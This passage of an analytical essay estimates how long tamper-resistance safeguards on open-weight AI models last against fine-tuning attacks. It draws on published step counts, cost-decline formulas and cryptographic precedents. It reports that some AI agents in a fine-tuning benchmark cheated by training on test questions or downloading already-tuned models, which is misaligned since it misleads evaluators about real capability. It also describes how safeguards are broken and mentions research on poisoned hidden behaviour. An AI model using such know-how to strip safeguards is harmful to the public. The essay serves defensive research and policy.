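Defenders of tamper-resistance research can reply that these failures mostly concern safeguards that hide a capability but leave it in the weights. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text largely restored the knowledge that RepNoise and TAR were supposed to have removed. If the text didn't contain that knowledge, the model must have had it already. To defeat such a safeguard, an attacker only has to find a way to switch the capability back on, and there may be one that takes very few training steps.

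Filtering the training data leaves less knowledge in the model for an attacker to restore. The attacker has to supply what is missing, which takes relevant text and enough training for the model to learn it. In Rosati and colleagues' terms, filtering probably leaves the model farther from the weights the attacker wants. This makes a sudden drop from thousands of steps to a few dozen less likely, and it is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

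This is a good reason to expect filtering to last longer, but outsiders have tested it less. TamperBench's experiments covered only safeguards that make models refuse. Filtering also can't replace refusal training for requests that need no specialist knowledge, because models need some of the knowledge that people could misuse.

The other reply is that a standard test is useful for comparing safeguards, even if it guarantees nothing. Rosati and colleagues' results partly support this. TAR's step counts varied enormously with the attack setting, but TAR beat the other four safeguards in the table in every setting, so a developer choosing among the five would have picked it each time. The developer still couldn't learn from this comparison whether TAR is good enough to justify releasing a dangerous model.

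### Agents that do the fine-tuning

Labour can also become cheaper after release, as AI agents become able to do the engineering. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can fine-tune a model without human help. Each agent got a small base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It had to find its own data and write its own training program. The study used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

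| Model or agent | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base models before training | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 23.2% |
| Official versions tuned by the models' developers | 51.1% |

The best agent was still far behind the developers' own teams. Its lead over the untrained models also looks bigger than it was, because those models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' gains may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. But on narrow tasks with a clear score, agents sometimes beat the official versions. One raised a model's accuracy at calling software functions to 89%, compared with 67% for the version Google had tuned for general use.

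The agents also did the kind of troubleshooting that makes fine-tuning slow for people. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 ran out of time on a training run, cut down the data, fixed a missing file and raised the model's coding score from 0% to 37.3%. The session lasted over nine hours and cost $4.62 in agent fees. With Opus 4.6, agent fees for all 28 tasks were about $600 to $750, or $21 to $27 per task, and the processor cost up to $30 more per task. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that somebody else had already tuned. Downloading a tuned model would still be useful to an attacker.

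None of this tested removing safeguards, and a commercial agent might refuse to help with that or its operator might notice. Attackers could avoid both problems by running an open-weight agent themselves, but the open-weight agents in the study did worse. The best, GLM-5, scored 13.9%, and several did no better than the untrained models. All of these agents date from March 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

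*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once an attacker has a model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance largely becomes a matter of raising the attacker's costs. How much the agent saves depends on what else the attacker has to pay for. Suppose an agent's session costs $57, including $30 of computing, and replaces a day of an engineer's work that would cost $800 plus the same $30. If suitable training text costs $20,000, as it might for a filtered model, the total falls from $20,830 to $20,057, or less than 4%. If the text costs almost nothing, as it may when the aim is only to stop a model refusing, the total falls by 93%.

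PostTrainBench's tasks also had automatic scoring and covered subjects with plenty of public training text. Someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge may have neither. The study is good evidence that the engineering work is getting cheaper, but it provides little evidence about the cost of collecting specialist text or checking whether the model's instructions would work.

### Gradual declines and jumps

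A cost falls gradually when many small improvements add up. The agents' scores fit this pattern because they rose over several months and the best agent still scored well below the official versions. Better training algorithms can also gradually reduce the computation needed. A developer can at least try to project such a trend.

In published evidence, the number of steps needed to break a safeguard falls in jumps far more often than it declines gradually. A jump happens when one new attack, dataset or piece of shared code makes the old figure irrelevant. In August 2024, TAR's developers claimed it could resist thousands of steps. Four months later, Qi and colleagues broke it within 1,000, and by February 2026 Rosati and colleagues needed as few as 66. RepNoise, another safeguard, held up no better than TAR.

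If the steps are of similar size, reducing their number from 500 to 66 cuts the computing cost by a factor of 7.6. At the rate they fell from 2023 to late 2025, one-year H100 rents would take almost nine years to fall that much. The rise in rents during 2026 offsets only a small part of such a drop.

The published record probably exaggerates how common jumps are, because a broken safeguard makes a more interesting paper than one that survives more tests. Most of the examples are safeguards that left the knowledge in the model. None of these studies shows a comparable collapse for filtered training data, though the 10,000-step result dates only from August 2025. The attacks that broke RepNoise and TAR would have worked on the day those models came out. Their protection was weaker from the start than people thought, so a projection based on hardware prices would have been wrong even with perfect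 price data.

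## How long does a cost barrier last?

A cost barrier lasts until tampering becomes cheap enough for a given attacker. If a safeguard costs $740,000 to break today, someone with $10,000 may have to wait three years or about eleven, depending mainly on whether better training algorithms make old models cheaper to tamper with. Better algorithms probably lower that cost much more slowly than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. For the filtered models, the tampering that researchers tested required far less than $10,000 of computing from the start, so the cost of computing was never a barrier to that attacker.

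### The lifetime formula

Let C be the circumvention cost today, B the attacker's budget and g the annual decline factor. After t years the cost is C / gᵗ. The barrier ends after T years, when the cost equals the budget:

C / gᵀ = B

Rearranging this to gᵀ = C / B and taking logarithms of both sides gives the barrier lifetime:

T = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

The table shows how many years a cost barrier lasts under four annual decline factors. Prices for one-year H100 rentals fell by a factor of about 1.26 a year until late 2025, and Epoch AI estimated a factor of 1.49 for purchases of new chips. The other two factors, 1.4 and 4.2, come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

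| Cost today / attacker's budget | g = 1.26 | g = 1.4 | g = 1.49 | g = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 29.9 | 20.5 | 17.3 | 4.8 |

A safeguard's lifetime grows only with the logarithm of its strength. Whatever its initial strength, making it ten times as expensive to break adds 6.8 years at g = 1.4, 5.8 years at g = 1.49 and 1.6 years at g = 4.2. A developer therefore has to turn a tenfold barrier into a hundredfold barrier to double its lifetime.

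For the same reason, a mistake about the cost usually matters less than a mistake about how fast it falls. If the true cost is half the estimate, the barrier ends 1.7 years sooner at g = 1.49. If the true rate is 4.2 instead of 1.49, a hundredfold barrier ends more than eight years sooner.

How long a barrier lasts depends as much on the attacker's budget as on the barrier's initial cost. At g = 1.49, a $740,000 barrier lasts about 11 years against an attacker with $10,000, but only about 5 years against one with $100,000.

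### The Forum post's calculation

The Effective Altruism Forum post that describes tamper resistance as a moving target uses two rates based on Epoch AI's estimates. Each year, hardware gives 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance to a third. Together, these would divide the cost of a given performance by 4.2 each year. The post treats 1.4 as a floor and 4.2 as an uncertain extrapolation.

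It then asks how strong a safeguard must be today to keep the cost above $10,000 for three years. Turning the formula around gives

C = B × gᵀ

If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, the required initial cost is $10,000 × 74.1, or about $741,000. The post rounds this to $700,000, which would fall about two weeks short of three years. If costs fall by a factor of 1.4 each year, about $27,000 is enough.

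The post puts the cost of the 10,000-step attack on a filtered model at $200. It concludes that even at the slower rate, a safeguard would have to be about 100 times as strong (137 times, to be exact) to last three years against the $10,000 attacker. At October's H100 prices, the computing for the attack costs $24 to $31, which would raise the multiple to roughly 900 to 1,100. Both comparisons treat the price of a test as the price of breaking the safeguard, a simplification the post acknowledges.

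Another of the post's examples is Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on DNA instead of text, which cost an estimated $10 million to train. The post uses this cost as the upper limit on what a safeguard could achieve, since nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train the same model without it. If costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, training stays above $100,000 for over a decade (13.7 years by the formula). If they fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, the post estimates that training will drop below $100,000 in about four years and below $10,000 in about six. The formula gives 3.2 and 4.8 years, so the post slightly overstates how long the barrier would last in its worst case.

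None of these corrections changes the post's conclusion much, but the choice between 1.4 and 4.2 does. A $740,000 barrier lasts 12.8 years at 1.4 and three years at 4.2.

### What the threefold gain measures

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated how quickly the computation needed to train a new model to a given level of performance had fallen. Tampering with a released model is a different problem, because the model's design and original training are already fixed.

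If the number of steps is fixed too, better algorithms can hardly reduce the cost, because the computation required is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and a new algorithm wouldn't change any of these terms. Software can still use processors more efficiently, and LoRA skips some of the operations, but these savings are limited and an attacker can't repeat them every year. For the price of 10,000 steps on a particular model, the algorithmic factor should therefore be close to 1, and g should be close to the change in the price of computing.

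Better algorithms could still reduce the number of steps an attacker needs, by an amount that depends on where past gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated those gains by training small models with and without various modern features and measuring how much extra computation the models without them needed to reach the same error.

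Most features saved less than half the computation. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of language model, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones. Extrapolating to the size of leading models in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

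An attacker can't use either of them on a released model, because changing its basic design would mean discarding the weights, and its number of parameters is already set. The attacker can choose a different optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, but in these experiments a better optimizer saved less than a factor of two.

The gains also depended heavily on the amount of computation. Earlier work estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of less than 100-fold, which is at most 1.5-fold a year. Their experiments used up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the 10,000-step attack on a filtered model takes about 10¹⁹. If algorithms for tampering improved 1.5-fold a year and hardware improved 1.4-fold, a $740,000 barrier would last 5.8 years.

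This comparison is only suggestive, because fine-tuning a large trained model differs from training a tiny one from scratch. The evidence for the effect of scale is also disputed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* left such effects out of its main model because they seemed negligible in its data. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts as conclusive that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the effect plausible but notes that the 2025 experiments extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

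Better training data may help an attacker more. The newsletter attributes most of the measured progress to better data, including text written by other AI models. An old model's original training is already over, so it can't benefit from better data. But the attacker chooses the fine-tuning text, and better text might teach the same thing in fewer steps. Nobody seems to have measured how fast this is improving for tampering, so there is no good number to put in the formula.

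*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also gives a threefold estimate, finding that algorithmic improvements lower the cost of reaching a given benchmark score by about a factor of three each year. This doesn't support the first estimate, because it covers the cost of running finished models. Much of the saving comes from people switching to newer models, which doesn't make an old one cheaper to fine-tune.

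### Newer estimates are higher and very uncertain

Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen since the threefold figure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, where each family's models were trained with the same methods, to find how much capability rises with computation alone.

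If k is the rise in capability per unit of log-computation, and Δb is the yearly rise that extra computation doesn't explain, the annual gain is

exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is inside the exponential, modest differences in k have large effects. The Llama 2 models, with a k of 0.20, gave a gain of about four times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models, with a k of 0.12, gave about 20 times. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that the gain is the same for small and large training runs, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

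The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a still higher estimate in December 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the minimum computation needed to reach a given benchmark score fell between 2023 and 2025. One way of averaging the results gives a 16-fold fall per year, and another gives about 60-fold. The paper's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

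The same method's estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and said that newer models are more likely to have been trained specifically for benchmarks. The commenter first blamed two inefficient models for the high result, but withdrew this after a rerun without them still gave 16 and 44. Both sides agreed that three was too low for this kind of progress.

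"Catch-up" progress includes learning from the output of models that already have the capability, so the estimate is more relevant to people training a copycat model than to anyone predicting what the leading developers can do next. However, it measures the computation needed to train a new model rather than to modify an existing one.

Epoch AI's newsletter article gives a best guess of a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The next table combines each estimate with a hardware improvement of a factor of 1.4 per year.

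| Algorithmic factor | Time for $740,000 to fall to $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 (fixed steps on a fixed model) | 12.8 years |
| 3 (the Forum post) | 3.0 years |
| 6, range 1 to 50 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.0 years (1.0 to 12.8) |
| 10, range 2 to 50 (Epoch AI) | 1.6 years (1.0 to 4.2) |
| 20, range 2 to 200 (MIRI) | 1.3 years (0.8 to 4.2) |

Raising the estimate of algorithmic progress from 1 to 3 shortens the barrier by almost ten years, while raising it from 3 to 20 shortens it by less than two more. It is therefore more useful for a developer to find out whether algorithmic progress applies to tampering at all than which high estimate is right.

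### Training a replacement

Algorithmic progress does apply to an attacker who gives up on the safeguarded model and trains a new one. A barrier therefore has two possible ends, and the earlier one counts:

lifetime = the shorter of the time until tampering is affordable and the time until retraining is affordable

Suppose a safeguard costs $740,000 to break and training an equivalent model costs $10 million. If the cost of tampering falls by a factor of 1.49 a year and the cost of training by a factor of 4.2, tampering reaches $10,000 after 10.8 years and training after 4.8 years. The faster fall in training costs can therefore end the barrier, even though it doesn't affect the cost of a fine-tuning step.

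The limit is already low for small models. Retraining a 6.9-billion-parameter filtered model from scratch without the filter would cost about $44,000 at October's rental prices. Even a perfect safeguard would therefore hold off an attacker with $10,000 for only about 4.4 years if costs fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, or about one year if they fell by a factor of 4.2. The run would take about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is closer to the scale at which researchers have found large algorithmic gains.

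The attacker would still need the training text and the skill to complete a much larger run. But the fast rate is much easier to justify here than for tampering, and estimates above three might be appropriate if the attacker can generate some of the data with other models.

According to the Forum post, the real limit could be well below the cost of full retraining. Most of what a general model learns is irrelevant to any particular misuse, so an attacker who adds only the missing knowledge should need less text. A safeguard can slow that learning, but it can't force the attacker to reteach the model everything else.

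### When costs don't fall smoothly

The formula assumes that the cost falls by the same factor every year. With a different factor each year, the barrier ends when

g₁ × g₂ × … × gₜ ≥ C / B

In a year when rents rise, the factor is below 1 and the barrier gets stronger. A $33,100 barrier lasts three years against a $10,000 budget if the factor is 1.49 every year. If the first year's factor is instead 0.74, roughly the effect of the rise in H100 rents during 2026, the cost climbs to about $44,700. At 1.49 from then on, the barrier lasts 4.8 years in total. The rise in rents adds almost 1.8 years because the cost doesn't fall in the first year and then takes nine months to return to $33,100.

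That extra time disappears if rents later return to their old trend, and it applies only to attackers who rent. A price rise also can't restore a barrier that has already fallen, because anyone who removed the safeguard when doing so was affordable can share the altered model.

If rents kept rising, ln(g) would be negative, and the formula would give a negative lifetime for a barrier above the attacker's budget. In that case, the attacker could never afford the job. A developer would be unwise to assume from one year's prices that rents will keep rising.

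A drop in the number of steps needed has the opposite effect. If a new method cuts the cost by a factor f, the barrier loses

ln(f) / ln(g) years

A tenfold drop therefore cancels a tenfold improvement in the safeguard. At g = 1.49, going from 500 steps to 66, as happened with TAR, would shorten the barrier's life by 5.1 years. A barrier with less time than that left would end immediately.

Filtered models seemed less vulnerable to such drops because their original training left out much of the dangerous knowledge. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo et al., 2026) reports that a filtered model can nearly match an unfiltered one on its training questions within a few hundred steps, at almost no extra cost. Each comparison used only three runs, and the filtered model still scored lower on questions it hadn't trained on (54%,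 compared with 60%). Even so, the result is a reason to be less confident that filtering protects a model from sudden drops.

### A barrier below the budget

When C is smaller than B, the formula also gives a negative number, but here it means that the attacker can already afford the attack, so the lifetime is best read as zero. For example, a 10,000-step attack that costs $30 would have to become more than 300 times as expensive to reach $10,000. With g at 1.4, the formula puts the end of the barrier 17 years ago, long before the model existed.

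This doesn't prove that an attacker with $10,000 could have broken the filtered models at release. The tested attacks mostly failed, and O'Brien and colleagues thought that good fine-tuning text might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the circumvention cost includes the text, the barrier could be well above $10,000. A fall in processor prices would not by itself lower the price of the text.

Suppose that K is the cost of computing and D the cost of everything else, and that only K falls. If D is less than the budget, the barrier ends after

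T = ln(K / (B − D)) / ln(g)

or immediately, if K is already small enough. If D is more than the budget, cheaper computing never ends the barrier. With $20,000 for text and $30 for computing, free processors would save the attacker only $30.

For the filtered models, the cost barrier's lifetime against an attacker with $10,000 is either zero or impossible to predict from hardware prices. An attacker who already has good enough text may be able to start at once. One who doesn't has to wait until somebody shares a collection or finds a cheap way to make one, which could happen next month or not for many years. Nothing suggests that specialist text gets cheaper at the rate g = 1.4, so the 2.1-year lifetime obtained by applying that rate to the combined $20,030 would be meaningless.

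### Do larger models make better barriers?

All of the published step counts that these estimates rely on come from fairly small models. The Forum post therefore asks how fast the circumvention cost would have to grow with size for a larger model's barrier to last three years. It uses a power law:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

where C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ parameters, N is the size of the larger model, and k is the exponent. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to break. If k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much.

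In an ordinary model, every token uses all the weights, so each step costs ten times as much when the model is ten times as large. This means k is 1 if the number of steps stays the same, higher if larger models need more steps, and lower if they need fewer. In a mixture-of-experts model, N can grow a great deal while the cost of a step barely changes.

The next table gives the exponent needed to keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. The $30 row uses the cost of the 10,000-step attack at October's H100 prices. The other starting costs come from the post.

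| Cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, g = 1.4 | 70 billion, g = 4.2 | 700 billion, g = 1.4 | 700 billion, g = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 2.96 | 4.39 | 1.48 | 2.20 |
| $200 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| $1,000 | 1.44 | 2.87 | 0.72 | 1.43 |
| $10,000 | 0.44 | 1.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 |

The post's claims about these exponents mostly hold up. At 4.2, a 70-billion-parameter model needs a nearly quadratic increase even if the smaller model already costs $10,000 to break. But at 1.4, an exponent below 1 is enough for a 70-billion-parameter model if the smaller one costs at least about $2,700 to break, not $10,000 as the post says. A safeguard would therefore have to cost about 14 times the post's $200 estimate to break, rather than 50 times. The $10,000 figure probably comes from trying only a few starting costs.

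If breaking a 7-billion-parameter model costs $200 and k is 1, breaking a 700-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000. Against an attacker with $10,000, that barrier would last about two years if costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, and about half a year if they fall by a factor of 4.2. If breaking the smaller model costs only $30, breaking the larger one would cost $3,000, which the same attacker could already afford.

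As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the cost of breaking a safeguard changes with model size. According to the post, k may be below 1 for many safeguards, because larger models often learn more from each example and are better at inferring missing knowledge from related facts. This is plausible, but the few relevant experiments have mixed results on whether safeguards on larger models are easier or harder to break.

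In the study closest to this question, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. For each filtered model, they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly.

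At 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 as much computation as the filtered model when the filter removed tokens, and about 1/30 as much when it removed documents. Both gaps were smaller for smaller models. The document figure is more relevant to the *Deep Ignorance* models because O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents.

Both numbers measure how much medical ability filtering kept the model from gaining, not how much fine-tuning it would take to restore that ability, so neither is a circumvention cost. An attacker who wanted everything the unfiltered model knows might have more to restore in a larger model. But one who needed only a certain level of skill might reach it sooner with a larger model, even if that model was further behind its unfiltered version. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning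 as a leading unlearning method, but this compares two kinds of safeguard and doesn't give a scaling exponent for model size.

Results for another safeguard, pruning, which removes selected weights, point the other way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports results for models that were pruned and then fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless examples. Pruning reduced harmfulness after this fine-tuning by 88% in a model with 8 billion parameters, 59% in one with 14 billion and 32% in one with 32 billion. The smallest was a Llama model and the other two were Qwen models, so the difference between the 8 and 14 billion models could be due to model family rather than size. All three results come from one amount of fine-tuning, so they don't show how much more the larger models would have withstood.

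Hossain and colleagues found that attacks could make models with 32 and 70 billion parameters about as harmful as smaller ones. They compared harmfulness rather than cost, though, and bringing a large model to the same score could cost much more.

Older research on fine-tuning is also mixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a finding that hidden behaviour planted during training is harder to remove from larger models. If safeguards worked the same way, they would also be harder to remove from larger models. The paper cites another study in which GPT-4 was vulnerable to a kind of malicious fine-tuning that the less capable GPT-3.5 couldn't learn from. In a third study it cites, an 11-billion-parameter model resisted tampered training data better than smaller models did.

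To estimate k, researchers would have to apply the same safeguard to several sizes of one model family, search for the best attack on each, and record what it cost to reach the same level of dangerous capability. According to the Forum post, one group is working on this for models of proteins.

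## How can a durability claim say when it expires?

A durability claim can have an expiry date if it includes the cost of an attack on a given day, the rate at which that cost falls and the attacker's budget. Cryptographers have published estimates of this kind for decades. The dates of some of their forecasts have now passed, and those forecasts were more accurate about hardware prices than about improvements in attacks.

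### DES and the price of trying every key

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US federal standard from 1977, scrambles a message with a secret key of 56 bits, each a 0 or a 1. An attacker can try one key after another until the message becomes readable. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of this exhaustive search.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, worked out how long the search would take attackers with different budgets. The last column gives the key length they thought necessary against each attacker in late 1995.

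| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a DES key | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds with custom chips | 75 |

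"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommends keys of at least 90 bits for data that must stay secret for 20 years. It assumes that the computing power available for a given cost doubles every 18 months, which means the cost of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of 1.59 each year. Twenty years contain 13.3 doublings, and one extra bit offsets each doubling, so the paper adds about 14 bits to the 75 needed at the time.

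Blaze and colleagues overestimated how quickly custom chips would find a DES key, at least for the first machine anyone built in public. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and had tried only about a quarter of them when it found the right one. An average search would have taken 4.7 days, compared with the three hours that Blaze and colleagues estimated for $300,000. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been much cheaper. Attacks on safeguards also become cheaper after the first one when later attackers can reuse the result of a search that the first attacker paid for.

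The forecast for programmable chips was almost exactly right. Blaze and colleagues expected that in ten years, $10,000 of equipment would find a DES key in less than a week. In 2006, researchers presented COPACOBANA, a codebreaking machine with 120 programmable chips that cost less than $10,000 to build. It took less than nine days on average to find a key, and SciEngines' *COPACOBANA*, a page by the machine's makers, lists a time of at most a week.

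### SHA-1 and the price of a better idea

Exhaustive search requires no new ideas, so its cost depends almost entirely on hardware. The cost of breaking SHA-1 depended on mathematics as well.

SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short, 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint rather than the file itself. Someone who can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can therefore get a signature on a harmless file and attach it to a harmful one.

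In October 2012, Schneier published a cost forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*. The best attack then known needed about 2⁶⁰ SHA-1 operations, which Walker calculated would take one server 8,192 years. He priced this at $350 per server-year, or $2.77 million in total. For later years, he assumed that the rent would stay the same while servers doubled in speed every 18 months, the rate Blaze and colleagues had used.

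The next table compares his forecast with the costs researchers reported. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 follow from his assumptions, though he didn't list those years.

| Year | Walker's forecast | Cost reported by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (projected) |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000, for the more expensive of two phases |
| 2020 | about $69,000 | $11,000 |

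By 2015 the forecast was six to nine times too high. Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away* quotes Schneier explaining that the forecast accounted for faster hardware but not for improvements in the attack, which he called "not predictable".

Researchers produced the first real SHA-1 collision in 2017. The higher price in the table is what Amazon would have charged for the second phase at its ordinary rates, and the lower one assumes an attacker who waits for cheap interruptible machines. Schneier (2017), in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, called the 2012 estimate "pretty accurate", which is fair for the total because two large errors cancelled out. The attack took the equivalent of 2⁶³·¹ operations, almost nine times as many as Walker assumed, but graphics cards made each operation much cheaper than it would have been on the servers in his estimate.

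Three years later, the errors no longer cancelled out. Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* reduced the work for a collision from 2⁶⁴·⁷ to 2⁶¹·² operations on the same model of graphics card, a factor of about 11. At Walker's rate of hardware improvement, the same saving would have taken more than five years. The reduction in work is large enough to explain the whole fall in cost from $110,000 to $11,000.

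They also carried out a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two files begins. They estimated it would cost $45,000 but paid $75,000, partly because they lost time preparing the attack and partly because graphics cards cost more to rent when they ran it. Rents moved with cryptocurrency prices then, much as they have moved with AI demand in 2026.

### How far the comparison holds

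The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now specifies the years in which each security strength is acceptable. A strength of 112 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2¹¹² operations. Under NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, federal agencies may protect new data at that strength through 2030. From 2031 they may use it only to process data protected earlier. Strengths of 128 bits or more have no end date. The website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* cites the fifth revision of NIST's document, from May 2020.

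Some people keep using a method after its end date. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and banned it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, but Leurent and Peyrin found that about 1% of the identity certificates issued in 2019 for PGP, a family of encryption programs, still relied on it.

Encrypted messages resemble released weights in that the protection on a copy can't be strengthened after someone else has it. An eavesdropper can copy a message today and keep it until breaking the encryption is affordable, and switching to longer keys later doesn't protect that copy. Whoever chooses the protection therefore has to make it strong enough for the end of the period it is meant to cover.

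A cryptographer who lengthens a key from 40 to 128 bits multiplies the number of possible values by 2⁸⁸, and the longer key takes little more computing to use. Nobody has found a setting that strengthens a safeguard in the same way. Longer simulated attacks made TAR resist attacks for longer, but every extra step required more computing from the developer, and the safeguard still failed against different attacks.

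Unlike a key, a safeguard can't cost more to defeat than it would cost to retrain the model without it. If costs fall at the rate Blaze and colleagues assumed, a safeguard would have to cost about $103 million to break today to still cost more than $10,000 in 20 years. Retraining a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* without the filter would cost about $44,000, so no safeguard on a model of that size could earn a 20-year rating against an attacker with $10,000.

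Retraining is the closest counterpart to exhaustive search, because anyone can calculate its cost in advance and it requires no new way of defeating the safeguard. Fine-tuning attacks are shortcuts. Blaze and colleagues left shortcuts out of their calculation, but warned that cryptographers consider it rash to assume there are none, and that many would at least double key lengths to allow for them. A safeguard that depends on the absence of shortcuts is therefore more like SHA-1, which was broken by a shortcut, than DES, which was broken by exhaustive search.

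A formula for a safeguard's expiry date can include the expected fall in hardware prices, as it did for DES, but not sudden improvements in attacks. A dated claim can account for those by listing events that would require retesting before the expiry date. Similarly, in 2015 an industry body was considering letting companies issue SHA-1 certificates for another year, but dropped the proposal after researchers published a lower estimate of the cost of an attack.

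### A curve instead of a single number

The expiry date of a durability claim is easier to estimate if the test result shows how the safeguard performed throughout the attack. Reporting only that a safeguard withstood 500 steps leaves out how close it came to failing and what happened at step 100.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tested eleven models every 100 steps during 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. They used four kinds of attack and multiplied two scores at each check:

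score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Here t is the number of steps so far. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two gives a model that has become useless a low score, even if it is safe.

They then add up the score over the whole attack to get the tamper resistance integral (TRI), which is the area under the curve:

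TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

where T is the length of the attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they seem to be averages per step.

Suppose a model's score is its capability multiplied by its safety, and two models each have a capability of 0.6. During a 500-step attack, safety falls from 0.75 to 0.35 in both, at step 400 in the first model and at step 50 in the second. A test at the end of the attack would give both a score of 0.21. Averaged over all 500 steps, the first scores 0.40 and the second 0.23.

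The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models were:

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 with no extra defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 with representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR came last of the eleven models because its capability averaged only 0.144. (The paper also gives its TRI as 0.161 in one place.) Its average safety score of 0.917 means it got about 92% of the four-option questions wrong. Guessing would get 75% wrong, so TAR was probably often failing to give a valid answer at all. If the paper had reported only safety, TAR would have looked like the best protected of these models.

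The small differences in the table don't mean much. Each test had only 100 questions, which gives a sampling error of up to about five percentage points. For Llama 3.1, halving the number of texts per step changed the TRI by 0.022, more than four times the gap between that model and the one with latent adversarial training. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini had the highest score, 0.358, with no special defence against tampering. A small model can score well on safety because it had little biology knowledge to begin with, so a high TRI doesn't necessarily mean a model resists tampering.

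For a dated claim, the curve is more useful than the integral. A model that scores 0.3 throughout has the same TRI as one that scores 0.5 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, but an attacker would treat them differently. A reader can use the curve to find the step at which dangerous knowledge returns and convert that step into dollars at current prices. When prices change, only the dollar labels on the horizontal axis need to change.

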